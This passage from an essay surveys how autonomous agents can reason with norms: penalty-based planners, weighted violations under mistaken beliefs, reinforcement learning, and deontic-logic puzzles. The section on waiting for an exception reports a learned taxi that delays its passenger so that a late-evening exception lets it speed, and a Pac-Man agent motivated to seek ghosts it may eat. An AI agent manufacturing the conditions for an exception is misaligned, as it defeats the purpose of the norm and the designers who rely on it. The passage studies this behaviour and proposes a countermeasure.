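The emergency plan goes down a "Do not enter" street and breaks the speed limit on all four roads, while the ordinary plan includes a stop for a school bus. In emergency mode, penalties matter only when plans are equally fast, so a plan that saved a single unit of time would be chosen however many ordinary norms it violated. But for norms that protect people, Tummala and Inclezan set a much larger penalty, such as 50 points, and add a hard constraint that excludes any plan incurring it.

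Even so, in one test the car drives towards a pedestrian crossing at 85 miles per hour, where the limit is 25, and then stops for the people crossing. Driving at 65 would have incurred the same three points and taken the same five units of time, because both scales treat the two speeds alike. A planner that works with costs distinguishes between options only if the designer has assigned them different costs, so the solver had no basis for selecting the lower speed.

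Tummala and Inclezan compared their planner with an earlier one by Harders and Inclezan, averaging running times over ten runs. In fourteen scenarios set in a building with locked doors and fires, the new planner took less than half a second and the old one two to four seconds. In thirteen traffic scenarios, the old planner took less than two seconds and the new one between 3.6 and 18.6, mainly because choosing speeds took more computation. Tummala and Inclezan then stopped the solver from considering norms about actions that the car could not physically perform at the time, which cut the longest running time to about six seconds. In six traffic scenarios, the old planner's "risky" mode, which takes the shortest plan and ignores the norms, produced a shorter plan than the new planner because it did not stop for people. The tests show that the method works in small worlds, but the penalties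 were illustrative, and Tummala and Inclezan want experts in ethics to help set them.

### When the agent is wrong about the facts

A car can choose the plan with the lowest penalty and still do badly if it has misjudged its surroundings. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) addresses this problem by combining a logic of norms with a logic of belief, or doxastic logic. Each norm has a weight. An agent violates a conditional obligation if the norm exists, its condition is true and the agent does not do what the norm requires. The cost of a decision is the total weight of the norms it violates.

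A decision has an objective cost, which depends on the facts, and a subjective cost, which depends on the agent's beliefs. If those beliefs leave several possibilities open, Engesser and Ciabattoni base the subjective cost on the worst one. They reject the best case as unrealistic, and they reject the average because the possibilities need not be equally likely.

In one example, an ambulance approaches a self-driving car from behind. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right for an approaching emergency vehicle. Another, with weight 2, forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. The car can't detect whether there is a cyclist. Moving right has a worst-case cost of 2 and staying in place has a cost of 1, so the car stays. If there is no cyclist, it has violated the first norm unnecessarily, although its decision was reasonable.

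Now suppose instead that the car is mistaken. A cyclist is beside it, but its sensors have missed her and it believes that the space is empty:

| Decision | Cost according to the car's beliefs | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 |
| Stay in lane | 1 | 1 |

The car moves right, expecting to violate nothing, but violates the more important norm. Raising that norm's weight to 200 would not help, because the car believes the norm's condition is false. Preventing the violation requires improving the sensors or making the car less certain of their readings.

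Engesser and Ciabattoni identify two conditions that together make the subjective and objective costs equal. The first is that the problem is local. This means that the agent has settled beliefs about which norms exist and whether it is doing what they mention, and that the norms' conditions refer only to the agent's beliefs. The rule about cyclists would become "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist", and the rule about ambulances would apply only if the car believed one was coming and could rule out a cyclist. The second is that the agent's beliefs are true.

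Making the norms local has a drawback in the case of the mistaken car. The car has wrongly ruled out a cyclist, so the reworded prohibition does not apply, and the reworded obligation requires it to move right. Both costs of moving right are now zero, even though the cyclist is in as much danger as before. The car can always follow the reworded rules, but a violation committed by mistake now counts as compliance. A designer who wants a record of such mistakes needs to keep the original norm as well, at least for judging the car afterwards.

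For local problems, finding the best decision reduces to weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem with efficient solvers. The solver must satisfy all hard constraints while minimising the total weight of the soft constraints it breaks. The translation fills in the agent's beliefs. For each norm, it adds a variable that is true exactly when the agent would violate the norm, and a soft constraint, with the norm's weight, that requires the variable to be false. If the car is unsure about the cyclist, it cannot violate the reworded obligation, because the obligation's condition is false, and it violates the reworded prohibition exactly when it moves right, so the solver chooses staying.

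The time the translation takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The translation requires every available decision to be consistent with the facts and norms. If the agent's beliefs are false, the solver still finds the best decision according to those beliefs, which may not be the best in fact. The theorem does not cover the mistaken car with the original norms, whose conditions concern the cyclist and the ambulance themselves. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation or tested how well it scales.

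### Learning to avoid violations

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards, so they do not need a description of the world to plan with. Alcaraz argues against teaching them norms by subtracting a penalty for each violation from the reward, because a large enough reward would then make any violation worthwhile. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation is no better, because it would raise a negative reward to zero and treat two violations the same as one.

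Alcaraz's agent, which builds on earlier work by Neufeld, keeps two separate estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of future violations. It first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations and then takes the most rewarding of these. In one illustration, an autonomous taxi in a town with a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour has to pick up a customer who is standing near a car park:

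| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the car park at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive to the car park at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive to the car park at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50. With a single score and a penalty of 30 per violation, it would have stopped on the road, for a total of 70.

During training, a separate program called the judge determines whether the taxi has violated a norm. It contains models of interested parties, such as the taxi company and the police, whose arguments determine whether an exception applies. The company's model contains an argument that taxis may stop on the road, and the police's model contains a counterargument that this exception does not apply if there is a parking space nearby. Another part of the pipeline learns such exceptions from data, so designers do not have to write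 them all by hand.

Alcaraz tested the agent in a simulated town of a hundred squares, with norms against speeding, stopping on the road and driving on the pavement. After two million training steps, it violated no norms and scored 77 points out of a possible 79. In a second version of the town, it scored the maximum of 140.5 points. Another agent, which Alcaraz allowed a margin of one violation, cut across the pavement when this earned a larger reward.

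The taxi also learned to obey a human operator who could switch the norm against speeding back on when an exception would otherwise have suspended it. But the operator cannot add a new norm after training, because the agent has never learned how to respond to it. New norms at run time are therefore harder to handle here than with the mechanism of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, which can apply a new norm at the next step.

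### What happens to the parts of a norm

These translations differ in how they treat obligations, prohibitions, deadlines and sanctions:

| Translation | Obligation | Prohibition | Deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling in N-2APL | goal that competes for time | excludes plans of lower rank | time limit, for obligations only | sets the norm's rank |
| Step-by-step execution | can insert an action | filters out actions | order of actions, but no clock time | none |
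| Planning with penalties | cost of leaving an action out | cost of taking an action | none | penalty points |
| Weighted violations | cost if the required thing is false | cost if the forbidden thing is true | none | weight |
| Reinforcement learning | violation signal | violation signal | none | none, apart from the signal |

Deadlines are handled worst, although other planners include them. Tummala and Inclezan mention a planner by Shams and colleagues that has deadlines, penalties and actions of different durations.

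Sanctions cause a less visible problem, because the number assigned to one can have two meanings. In N-2APL it reflects how much the agent would mind the sanction, so a robot whose rich owner doesn't mind fines would give the red-light rule a low rank. Engesser and Ciabattoni's weights measure how serious the violation is, so they would be the same for every owner. Fines are often small for serious wrongs and sometimes large for trivial ones, so a designer who copies the weights from a table of fines will sometimes get the wrong behaviour.

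### Waiting for an exception

In the second version of Alcaraz's town, the taxi faced no penalty for delaying before it picked up its passenger. An exception to one norm let a taxi break the speed limit if it was carrying a passenger in the evening and running late. The taxi learned to wait until evening, pick up its passenger and then speed. It violated no norm and earned the highest possible score.

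Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and finds the same incentive in a version of Pac-Man that Neufeld and colleagues used. The player must not eat ghosts, but may eat an orange one beside it in self-defence. Since it earns points for every ghost it eats, it has a reason to seek out orange ones. Similarly, Alcaraz attributes part of the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns to people wanting a permitted reason to go outside.

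A lawmaker can do little about the dogs, since a ban would also affect people who just want a dog, and anyone can lie about their motives. The designer of a learning agent has more options. Alcaraz proposes a further estimate that ranks below violations but above reward. It counts behaviour that an exception excuses, but only if the agent was responsible for the exception. The agent is responsible if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. By this test, a taxi that waits for evening when it could have delivered its passenger earlier is responsible for being late, while one that was stuck behind an accident is not. The two taxis may then drive at the same speed on the same road under the same exception, so the agent needs to track how the exception arose as well as whether it applies.

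## Whether the logic of obligation survives the reduction

An engineer's translation only has to produce suitable behaviour, but a definition of obligation should also yield the right conclusions about who is obliged to do what. Logicians test for this with short cases in which a natural-looking formula gives an absurd result. In five of these cases, obligations seem to behave differently from goals, which would be a problem for anyone who defines obligations as goals. Standard deontic logic is a useful comparison because it takes obligation as basic. If it also fails a case, the reduction can't be the only cause of the failure.

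### Two obligations that conflict

US anti-terror law required SWIFT, which handles international money transfers, to disclose information about its customers, while European law required it not to. Pigozzi and van der Torre mention this as one of many everyday conflicts of obligation. Such a conflict is a contradiction in standard deontic logic, because axiom D rules out an obligation to disclose alongside an obligation not to. Dropping D doesn't help much, because the rest of the logic still combines the two into an obligation to disclose and not disclose. Since everything follows from a contradiction, everything then becomes obligatory.

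Most models also require an agent's goals to be consistent, so SWIFT could not have both goals at once. But if each legal system is an agent, the conflicting goals belong to different agents, and neither agent's own goals are inconsistent. The American system's goal is disclosure and the European system's is nondisclosure, so SWIFT has an obligation under each.

Conflicts within one system are harder. Suppose a rescuer has a duty to save each of two identical twins, Anna and Beth, but can reach only one. In constrained input/output logic, the full version of the rule system that Boella and van der Torre use, there are two largest consistent sets of rules, one for each twin. On the credulous reading, the rescuer ought to save Anna and ought to save Beth, but it doesn't follow that the rescuer ought to save both. On the sceptical reading, which keeps only what both sets yield, the rescuer ought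 to save at least one. Boella and van der Torre's simplified version cannot express this obligation because it leaves out "or", but they could restore "or" without changing their definition of obligation.

Other logics avoid the contradiction by never combining obligations, but John Horty showed that this blocks some correct inferences. In his example, Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and he ought not to fight. Smith clearly ought to perform alternative service, but this follows only if the two obligations combine. The constrained logic gets both cases right. It combines Smith's obligations because they are compatible and belong to the same set.

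Engesser and Ciabattoni use a weaker logic in which an action can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. When two norms conflict, their agent violates the one with the lower weight. If the weights are equal, it may save either twin, but it still violates its obligation to the other. Some philosophers would object that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, so one of the two obligations must have been merely apparent. These philosophers can treat the credulous reading as a list of apparent obligations and the sceptical reading as a list of real ones.

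### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about duties that arise when someone violates another duty. It consists of four sentences:

1. It ought to be that a certain man goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The sentences seem consistent, none seems to follow from the others, and together they imply that he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. With g for "he goes" and t for "he tells them", the obvious formulas are:

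1. Og
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O¬t
4. ¬g

By axiom K, formulas 1 and 2 imply Ot. Formulas 3 and 4 imply O¬t, which contradicts Ot under axiom D. Rewriting formula 3 as O(¬g → ¬t), to match the form of formula 2, removes the contradiction but makes formula 3 redundant, because it then follows from Og. Rewriting formula 2 as g → Ot, to match the form of formula 3, makes formula 2 redundant, because it then follows from ¬g.

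A less obvious attempt puts both conditionals under necessity, as □(g → Ot) and □(¬g → O¬t). The four formulas are now consistent and independent, but they imply Og and O¬t, so in every acceptable world the man goes without telling his neighbours. Pigozzi and van der Torre make this objection about a similar example. The result is worse for Anderson, because on his intended reading of necessity, people fulfil their obligations in every acceptable world. The man goes in all of these worlds, so in each he ought to tell his neighbours and does, which contradicts O¬t.

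The original formulas show more clearly why Anderson's reduction fails. Staying at home implies V, a violation, and so does going without telling. Since the man is in fact staying at home, telling implies V as well. So all his options involve a violation, contrary to the assumption that violation is avoidable. V indicates only whether something has gone wrong, so it is the same for staying at home quietly and staying at home after telling the neighbours to expect help.

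The logic of acceptance reuses V and has a similar problem. If a village accepts all three norms, and the third takes effect because the man stays at home, its members accept that a violation is certain. The logic allows this without contradiction because it doesn't require violations to be avoidable. But the members then accept that anything implies a violation, so everything becomes obligatory. A simple conflict between two obligations has the same effect.

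Constrained input/output logic writes the norms as rules:

⊤ → go

go → tell

stay → don't tell

Before the man decides, the rules yield that he should go and should tell. Once it is settled that he will stay at home, the logic drops the rule that he should go, because its output contradicts that fact. The rule that he should tell if he goes no longer applies, and the last rule yields that he should not tell. All three rules are needed, since removing any one changes the output in some situation.

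However, we can no longer derive that the man ought to go, so nothing in the logic shows that he has done anything wrong. Logicians call this the drowning problem, and Boella and van der Torre's reduction avoids it. If the village is a normative agent, it also has the goal of recognising the man's absence as a violation, and this goal applies precisely when he stays at home. The reduction also helps to distinguish violations from exceptions, which the bare logic treats in much the same way. The normative agent has the goal V for a violation and ¬V for an exception.

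A BOID agent also reaches the right conclusion about telling. Its belief that it is staying at home blocks the rule about going and triggers the rule against telling. But the agent keeps no record of the blocked rule, so it has no record of violating it.

Weights give the same answer by arithmetic. Suppose the duty to go has weight 5, the duty to tell if he goes has weight 2, and the duty not to tell if he stays has weight 1:

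| | He tells them | He doesn't tell them |
|---|---|---|
| He goes | 0 | 2 |
| He stays | 6 | 5 |

If he stays at home, he does better not to tell. As Engesser and Ciabattoni point out, this holds for any positive weights, because the weights of two violated norms always add up to more than the weight of the first alone. Other choices depend on the weights. If going had weight 1 instead of 5, a man whose phone was dead would do better to stay at home than to turn up unannounced.

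Goals can have fallbacks as well. A traveller's goal may be to catch the nine o'clock train and, if she misses it, to phone her host. Her plans would be hard to express in a logic with only unconditional goals, just as the obligations of Chisholm's man are hard to express in standard deontic logic.

### Permissions that somebody has granted

Standard deontic logic defines a permission as the absence of an obligation to the contrary. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss a small legal code with two rules: people who work must pay tax, and adults may vote. By the standard definition, adults may also whistle, because the code doesn't mention whistling. But only the explicit permission to vote limits how the rules can later change. As the legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin observed, a lower authority cannot prohibit what a higher one has explicitly permitted. A town council could therefore ban whistling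 but not voting.

To represent this, Pigozzi and van der Torre keep permissive norms in a separate set and define two kinds of explicit permission. An action is statically permitted if it follows from the obligations together with at most one permissive norm. For example, an unemployed adult has a static permission to vote. An action is dynamically permitted if forbidding it would prevent somebody from using a static permission. Unemployed people are dynamically permitted to vote, even when their age isn't specified, because banning them from voting would stop unemployed adults from voting.

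Boella and van der Torre define a permission as the normative agent's goal of not treating an action as a violation. If the agent has this goal for adults who vote, it also has it for unemployed adults who vote, because a rule still applies when its condition becomes more specific. The definition does not yield the wider permission for unemployed people in general, but it can provide the same protection if the council's ban enters the system as a lower-ranking goal. The permission then overrides the ban whenever an unemployed adult votes. A designer has to set the ranking to match the authorities' actual powers, since a higher-ranking ban would defeat the permission.

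Offers of a choice cause another difficulty. "You may have tea or coffee" normally means that the guest may choose either, but standard deontic logic does not allow this inference. In that logic, "you may have tea" already implies "you may have tea or burn the house down", so adding the inference would give any guest who may have tea permission to burn the house down. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, instead read permission to post a letter or burn it as two separate permissions. Boella and van der Torre could do the same.

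Huimin Dong describes a related problem in an abstract in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023). In many logics, permission to do one thing implies permission to do it together with something else, even something forbidden. In Boella and van der Torre's theory, a guest with separate permissions for tea and coffee may take both, unless a higher-ranking goal forbids it.

Permissions are a more serious problem for an account that turns every norm into a goal of the person it applies to. A woman who learns that she may vote does not thereby gain a goal of voting or of not voting, so the permission cannot be turned into a goal of hers. Treating the permission as the legislator's goal avoids this problem. BOID does not reduce obligations to goals, but it has no component for permissions either, and Engesser and Ciabattoni's explicit norms are all obligations or prohibitions. In the logic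 of acceptance, members could accept that entering a field is not a violation, which differs from not accepting that it is one. But because V covers every violation, they would be accepting that nobody who enters a field breaks any rule. To avoid this, the logic would need a separate V for each act, as Boella and van der Torre have.

### Consequences that nobody wants

BIO agents need a stronger rule to keep a dental patient from intending the pain of a filling. She clearly doesn't have that goal, since she wouldn't look for another dentist if the treatment turned out to be painless. But many logics of goals include a principle that gives it to her:

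GOAL(p) ∧ BEL(p → q) → GOAL(q)

Dignum and colleagues explain that logicians adopted this principle as an improvement. Under the usual axiom K and the rule that every theorem is a goal, an agent has as a goal everything that its goals logically imply, whether or not it has noticed the implication. The revised principle makes these further goals depend on the agent's beliefs, but it still counts the pain as a goal.

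Obligation has a parallel problem, which the logician Lennart Åqvist described in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation* gives a version in which robbers are in a bank and Jones, the guard, ought to know that they are robbing it. Nobody can know something false, so "Jones knows that the bank is being robbed" implies that the bank is being robbed. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory, so the bank ought to be robbed.

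Anderson's reduction gives the same result. If there is necessarily a violation whenever Jones doesn't know about a robbery, then there is also necessarily a violation whenever no robbery occurs, because he can't know about a robbery that didn't happen. The same reasoning applies to acceptance, since a group accepts the logical consequences of what it accepts.

The normative agent in Boella and van der Torre's theory does not have this problem, because the theory applies the agent's beliefs before its goals and never applies beliefs to the goals. A city that wants a new road and believes that roads bring noise does not acquire the goal of noise. The goal that Jones know about the robbery also does not produce a goal that there be a robbery, because the simplified logic has no rule for weakening an output to something that follows from it.

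This order also blocks some reasonable inferences. Suppose the city wants no obstructions and believes that a robot parked at the kerb counts as one. It will recognise a parked robot as a violation, but the theory doesn't imply that the city has the goal that robots not park there. A robot that wants to know its duties in advance has to work out which actions would lead to violations.

BOID does the opposite. It returns to its beliefs each time it adds a goal, so the conference traveller discovers that a good hotel would exceed the budget. But the same step puts the patient's pain into the set that the agent passes to its planner. Engesser and Ciabattoni avoid the problem by allowing only simple statements as the content of norms and drawing no conclusions from them. Their language cannot express Jones's duty, because it has no obligations to believe or know something.

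### The doctor who has not been told

Uma is a doctor whose neighbour Sam has fallen ill, but she doesn't know this. According to Pacuit and colleagues, she has no obligation to treat him until his daughter Ann tells her he is ill.

Their logic describes the world as a set of possible histories, each with a value that represents what is good for society. They leave it to ethicists or courts to explain where the values come from. An action is good if all the best continuations of the actual history include it, and an agent has a knowledge-based obligation to do it only if she knows that it is good. In Uma's case the values are:

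| | Uma treats or offers to treat Sam | Uma does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sam is ill | 1 | 0 |
| Sam is well | 1 | 2 |

The bottom row reflects the embarrassment of offering treatment to a healthy man. Sam is ill, so treating him is good, but from what Uma has seen, he might be well, in which case doing nothing would be better. If Uma can rely on Ann to be truthful, Ann's message rules out the bottom row, and Uma becomes obligated to treat Sam. Ann was obligated too, to send the message, because the best histories are those in which Sam gets treatment.

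In a second case from Pacuit and colleagues, Uma is about to inject a patient with the drug that usually works best. She doesn't know that this patient is allergic to it, but Rebecca, a nurse, does. An obligation that depends on knowledge can't disappear when Uma learns more, because an action that is best in every history she considers possible remains best when she rules some of them out. Pacuit and colleagues therefore say that Uma has only a default obligation to give the usual drug, based on the histories she finds most plausible. When Rebecca tells her about the allergy, as Rebecca ought to, Uma's default obligation changes to giving a different drug.

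*From Actions to Obligations* (2026) gives numbers for a similar case. One drug almost always works but is useless for a patient with the allergy, and the other works 40 per cent of the time for everybody. For a doctor who hasn't heard about the allergy, the expected values are 50 and 40, so she should give the first drug. After her colleague tells her about it, the values are 0 and 40, so she should give the second.

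What the ignorant doctor ought to do differs from what anyone could expect of her, and the disagreement is partly about which of the two to call an "obligation". Pacuit and colleagues reserve the word for what the doctor, Uma, knows to be good. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) instead holds that doctors ought to stop a patient's bleeding even if they don't know how, but that their ignorance excuses them for failing. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) distinguishes three kinds of "ought". In its example, a doctor objectively ought to give an anaesthetic in some situations and withhold it in others, but she can't tell which situation she is in. Subjectively, given only what she knows, she isn't required to do either. Given her beliefs about what is likely, she ought to give it, and she knows this. Scheall and Crutchfield, in *The misplaced,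 if not erroneous, nature of many obligation attributions*, think knowledge matters even earlier, because what people know and don't know determines which options they have.

Ignorance is not always an excuse. If a hospital patient has a heart attack, the hospital can't defend itself by saying that nobody noticed, because it has a duty to monitor its patients. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a similar example of a doctor who prescribes a fatal drug without considering that it might kill. His degree of blame is zero if judged by what he believed, but may be high if judged by what he should have believed.

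Boella and van der Torre's six conditions don't mention what the person with the obligation knows. If a medical authority has the goal that doctors treat sick neighbours and has assigned it to Uma, she has an obligation to treat Sam before Ann says anything. The theory can still allow for her ignorance in two ways. If the authority counts a failure to treat as a violation only after somebody has told the doctor, Uma has no obligation until then, as in Pacuit and colleagues' logic. If the authority counts her failure as a violation but has no goal of punishing it, the fourth condition fails, so she has no obligation as the six conditions define it. She still has one under their simpler 2003 definition of obligations without sanctions, which requires only the first three conditions. Having a duty but facing no penalty for failing in it amounts to having an excuse. Engesser and Ciabattoni offer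 a similar choice, since a norm's condition can be either that Sam is ill or that Uma believes he is.

In BOID, by contrast, Uma's rule about treating sick neighbours doesn't apply until she observes or believes that Sam is ill. This works for deciding what to do, but anyone who wants to record her objective duty must do so outside her program. On the acceptance account, she has the duty even if she doesn't know that Sam is ill, but in an informal institution she must know and accept the norm itself.

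A definition that reduced Uma's obligations to her own goals would imply that she has no duty of any kind to Sam, since she has no goal concerning his illness. Its defenders could appeal to the goals she would have if she knew he was ill. That works for a conscientious doctor, but a callous one would not acquire the goal even if she knew, though she has the same duty.

Pacuit and colleagues' account has a weakness unrelated to ignorance. A man alone on a beach who sees a boy drowning has a default obligation to help. If there are fifty people on the beach, they say, he no longer has one, because an obligatory action must occur in *all* the best histories, and someone else might be the rescuer in some of them. The same reasoning applies to each of the fifty, so the group has an obligation that none of its members has. A normative agent could instead assign everyone present the goal of rescuing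 the boy or calling for help.

### Which failures come from the reduction

Standard deontic logic does not reduce obligations to goals, but it still fails on conflicting obligations, Chisholm's sentences, explicit permissions and side effects. In each case, an account with conditional rules, priorities or fewer automatic inferences does better, whether or not it reduces obligations to goals. Reduction causes problems for permissions and unknown duties only if the goals belong to the person who has the obligation. A permission gives her no goal, and she may have a duty but no matching goal because she doesn't know or care about the duty. Neither problem arises if the goals belong to an authority. Theories that explain how norms produce goals without defining obligation, such as Conte and Castelfranchi's, can use whichever logic works best.

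| Account | Conflict | Chisholm's case | Explicit permission | Side effects | Duty the agent doesn't know of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | contradiction | contradiction or redundancy | no | become obligatory | exists, with no account of excuses |
| Anderson's reduction | contradiction | contradiction | no | become obligatory | exists, with no account of excuses |
| Group acceptance, using V | everything is obligatory | everything is obligatory | needs a V for each act | become obligatory | exists if she accepts the norm |
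| Goals of a normative agent | allowed between systems; ranked within one | right answer, violation recorded | yes | avoided | exists, and can be excused |
| Goals of the person with the duty | one goal has to go | right answer if goals are conditional | no | depends on the logic | doesn't exist |
| BOID | rule with priority wins | right answer, violation not recorded | no | enter the set of goals | not derived |
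| Weighted violations | lower weight gives way, violation recorded | right answer | no | avoided | depends on how the norm is worded |

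## Whether an agent moved only by its own goals is following a norm

A definition of obligation could handle all the logicians' cases correctly and still describe robots that only respond to threats. Boella and van der Torre's selfish walker keeps out of the field because it expects punishment, much as someone hands money to a robber. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent is following a norm and, if it isn't, whether an agent with other kinds of beliefs and goals could be.

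### Being obliged and having an obligation

H. L. A. Hart, whose remarks on chess players Southwood and Eriksson build on, discusses such a robbery in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A gunman orders a man to hand over his money or be shot. If the man pays, he was obliged to, but it would be wrong to say that he had an obligation to. "He was obliged" mainly describes his beliefs and motives: he expected to suffer if he refused, and he paid to avoid it. The threat has to be serious and believable, so a gunman who only threatened to pinch him would not have obliged him to pay. The phrase also normally implies that the man did pay.

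A man called up for military service has an obligation to report even if he is sure nobody will catch him, and even if he stays at home. A hardened swindler may feel no pressure to pay his rent when he leaves without doing so, but he still had an obligation to pay. So a person's beliefs and motives are neither sufficient nor necessary for an obligation. If Hart is right, nobody can define an obligation by the goals of the person who has it.

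Some theorists, including the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, left out the person's psychology and defined an obligation by the likelihood of punishment for disobedience. Hart replies that this would make it contradictory to say that a man had an obligation to report for service but was in no danger of punishment because he had bribed the police. Yet people say and understand such things. His more fundamental objection is that breaking a rule not only makes punishment likely but is also a reason and a justification for it. A judge deciding whether to fine a driver can't settle the question by predicting their own decision.

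Hart calls this the internal aspect of rules. An observer who takes the external point of view may notice that cars usually stop at a red light, and treat the light as a sign that they are about to stop. A driver who takes the internal point of view treats the light as a signal to stop, and as grounds for criticising anyone who doesn't. According to *The Force of Norms?*, Hart holds that at least the officials of a legal system must take the internal point of view, but not everyone has to. A robot that waits only to avoid a fine can therefore be subject to a genuine law, provided that the people who fine it are applying a standard.

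Boella and van der Torre's definition escapes the objection about the bribed police. Its clauses about sanctions concern what the normative agent wants to do about a violation, however unlikely it is to succeed, so the man who has bribed the police still has his obligation. The fundamental objection is harder to answer, because the gunman seems to meet all six conditions. He wants his victim to pay, would treat a refusal as disobedience and would then want to shoot. He would rather have no refusals and no shooting, and the victim would rather not be shot. The theory excludes the gunman on grounds outside the six conditions. A normative agent exists only because a community attributes attitudes to it and delegates goals to it, and nobody has delegated anything to the gunman. Their answer to Hart therefore has to rely on their account of delegation, since the clauses about sanctions fit a robbery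 as well as a law.

### Caring about the violation but not the penalty

Boella and van der Torre can also reply that recognising a violation and punishing it are separate steps in their theory, so an agent may care about the first and not the second. Slavkovik and colleagues divide the process further. In their design, a system monitors behaviour, then assesses the kind of disobedience, then sends the case to the appropriate form of enforcement. Civil disobedience and trolling both lead to a sanction, but the system also records civil disobedience as a sign that the norm may need reform, while trolling has no influence on reform. How an official classifies an act can therefore matter even when the penalty is the same.

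A norm without a sanction is a good test of this reply. Suppose the society with the fenced fields abolishes the penalty for trespass but keeps the rule. Under the simpler 2003 definition, walkers still have an obligation to keep out. Three walkers want to go in, but each has one stronger motive not to. They correspond roughly to three kinds of agent that Castelfranchi lists: those sensitive only to legal and economic sanctions, those also sensitive to reputation, and those also sensitive to their own values.

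| What the walker most wants | Penalty, field watched | No penalty, field watched | No penalty, field unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid punishment | keeps out | goes in | goes in |
| Not to be recognised as a violator | keeps out | keeps out | goes in |
| To do what the rule requires | keeps out | keeps out | keeps out |

The reply only partly works for the second walker, which cares about being judged to have broken the rule even without a penalty. The normative agent can't recognise a violation it doesn't know about, so this walker can avoid that judgment by trespassing unseen. Only the third walker, a respectful agent, is guided by the rule when neither punishment nor discovery is possible. The theory can describe this walker without any new kind of attitude, but the clauses about sanctions don't help explain its behaviour.

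Hart might not call the rule about the fields an obligation once the penalty has gone. He thinks a rule imposes obligations when people insist on conformity and put serious pressure on anyone who deviates. They also typically believe the rule protects something important, and that following it may require sacrifice. Etiquette and grammar have real rules, but these don't impose obligations in Hart's sense, so one only *ought* to take off one's hat. The pressure may be only disapproval or an appeal to the offender's sense of shame, so the obligation survives if the neighbours still reproach trespassers. If nobody would even disapprove, Hart would probably say the rule remains but no longer imposes an obligation, which is a stricter view than Boella and van der Torre's.

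### Obeying for the right reason

Castelfranchi thinks the third walker is the kind of agent norms are meant to produce. He thinks whoever issues a norm wants people to conform out of respect for the norm and for the authority behind it. He compares a norm to a general's order. A soldier who carries it out from friendship, from pity or because he agrees with the plan has done what the general wanted but has not treated it as an order. Someone who conforms by accident is even further from obeying.

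Sanctions are secondary in this account. They apply only when someone has violated the norm, which Castelfranchi calls the sub-ideal case. An authority's primary task is to proclaim the norm and get people to recognise it as a norm, not as a mere request or an abuse of power. Monitoring and punishment come after that. He also notes that society needs less surveillance when people respect norms for their own sake, because they can hardly hide what they do from themselves.

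A person can respect a norm in this way without understanding it. A mother wants her child to brush his teeth to prevent decay, but the child brushes them to obey her and make her happy. Castelfranchi thinks the relation between governments and citizens is usually the same. He contrasts the "have to" of norms with a technical "have to", as in "to open this door you have to turn the key", which depends on wanting the door open. Someone who has accepted a norm has to do what it requires, without any "in order to".

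By this standard, the robot that waits at red lights only because it wants to prevent accidents is not following a norm. It shares the rule's purpose, so it is what Castelfranchi calls a cooperator, whereas norms address people as subjects. Many designers would prefer this robot to one that obeys without asking why, and Castelfranchi also sees a danger in such obedience. He describes obedience to norms as "alienated" because people give up their own judgment to others, with no guarantee that a norm serves the public rather than the legislators. But he considers some of this alienation unavoidable, since nobody can understand the reasons for every public decision.

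Castelfranchi's claim that norms include a demand about motives is more convincing for some norms than for others. Parents who teach a child not to lie would be disappointed to learn that she tells the truth only when they might check, but a tax office rarely cares why people pay. Castelfranchi can answer that the tax office is accepting less than ideal obedience, and he does count obeying to avoid a penalty as sub-ideal. But it is hard to believe that every parking regulation includes a demand about drivers' motives.

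His account does help with an ambiguity in the phrase "its own goals". A goal may be an agent's own simply because the agent pursues it, or because it serves the agent's private interests. In the first sense, everyone who acts intentionally is moved by their own goals, including someone who obeys purely out of respect for the law. Pursuing one's own goals is in tension with following a norm for its own sake only in the second sense. A reduction to goals needs only the first sense, although many of the agents that researchers have built are selfish.

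### Whether a promise gives a reason to someone who doesn't care

If a designer deletes the robot's goal of respecting norms and leaves it no other goal that waiting would serve, the rule still applies to it. Whether the robot still has a *reason* to wait depends on who is right in a dispute between John Searle, whose work on institutional facts Boella and van der Torre draw on, and the philosopher Bernard Williams.

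In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead from motives the person already has to doing it. These motives include loyalties, projects and emotional dispositions as well as desires. Deliberation can also correct mistakes. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a glass of petrol for gin has no reason to add tonic and drink it, though he thinks he does. Williams also discusses Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he must join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If nothing in his motives would lead him to enlist, Williams thinks he has no reason to, whatever his family says.

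Williams argues that if something is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for Owen to enlist *for* that reason, which would then help explain his action. Williams adds that a consideration unconnected to any of Owen's motives could not move him to act. Owen's family might reply that he would be moved if he came to see that they were right. Williams answers that deliberation has to start from something, and that the deliberation producing this new motive would have to start from none of Owen's existing motives.

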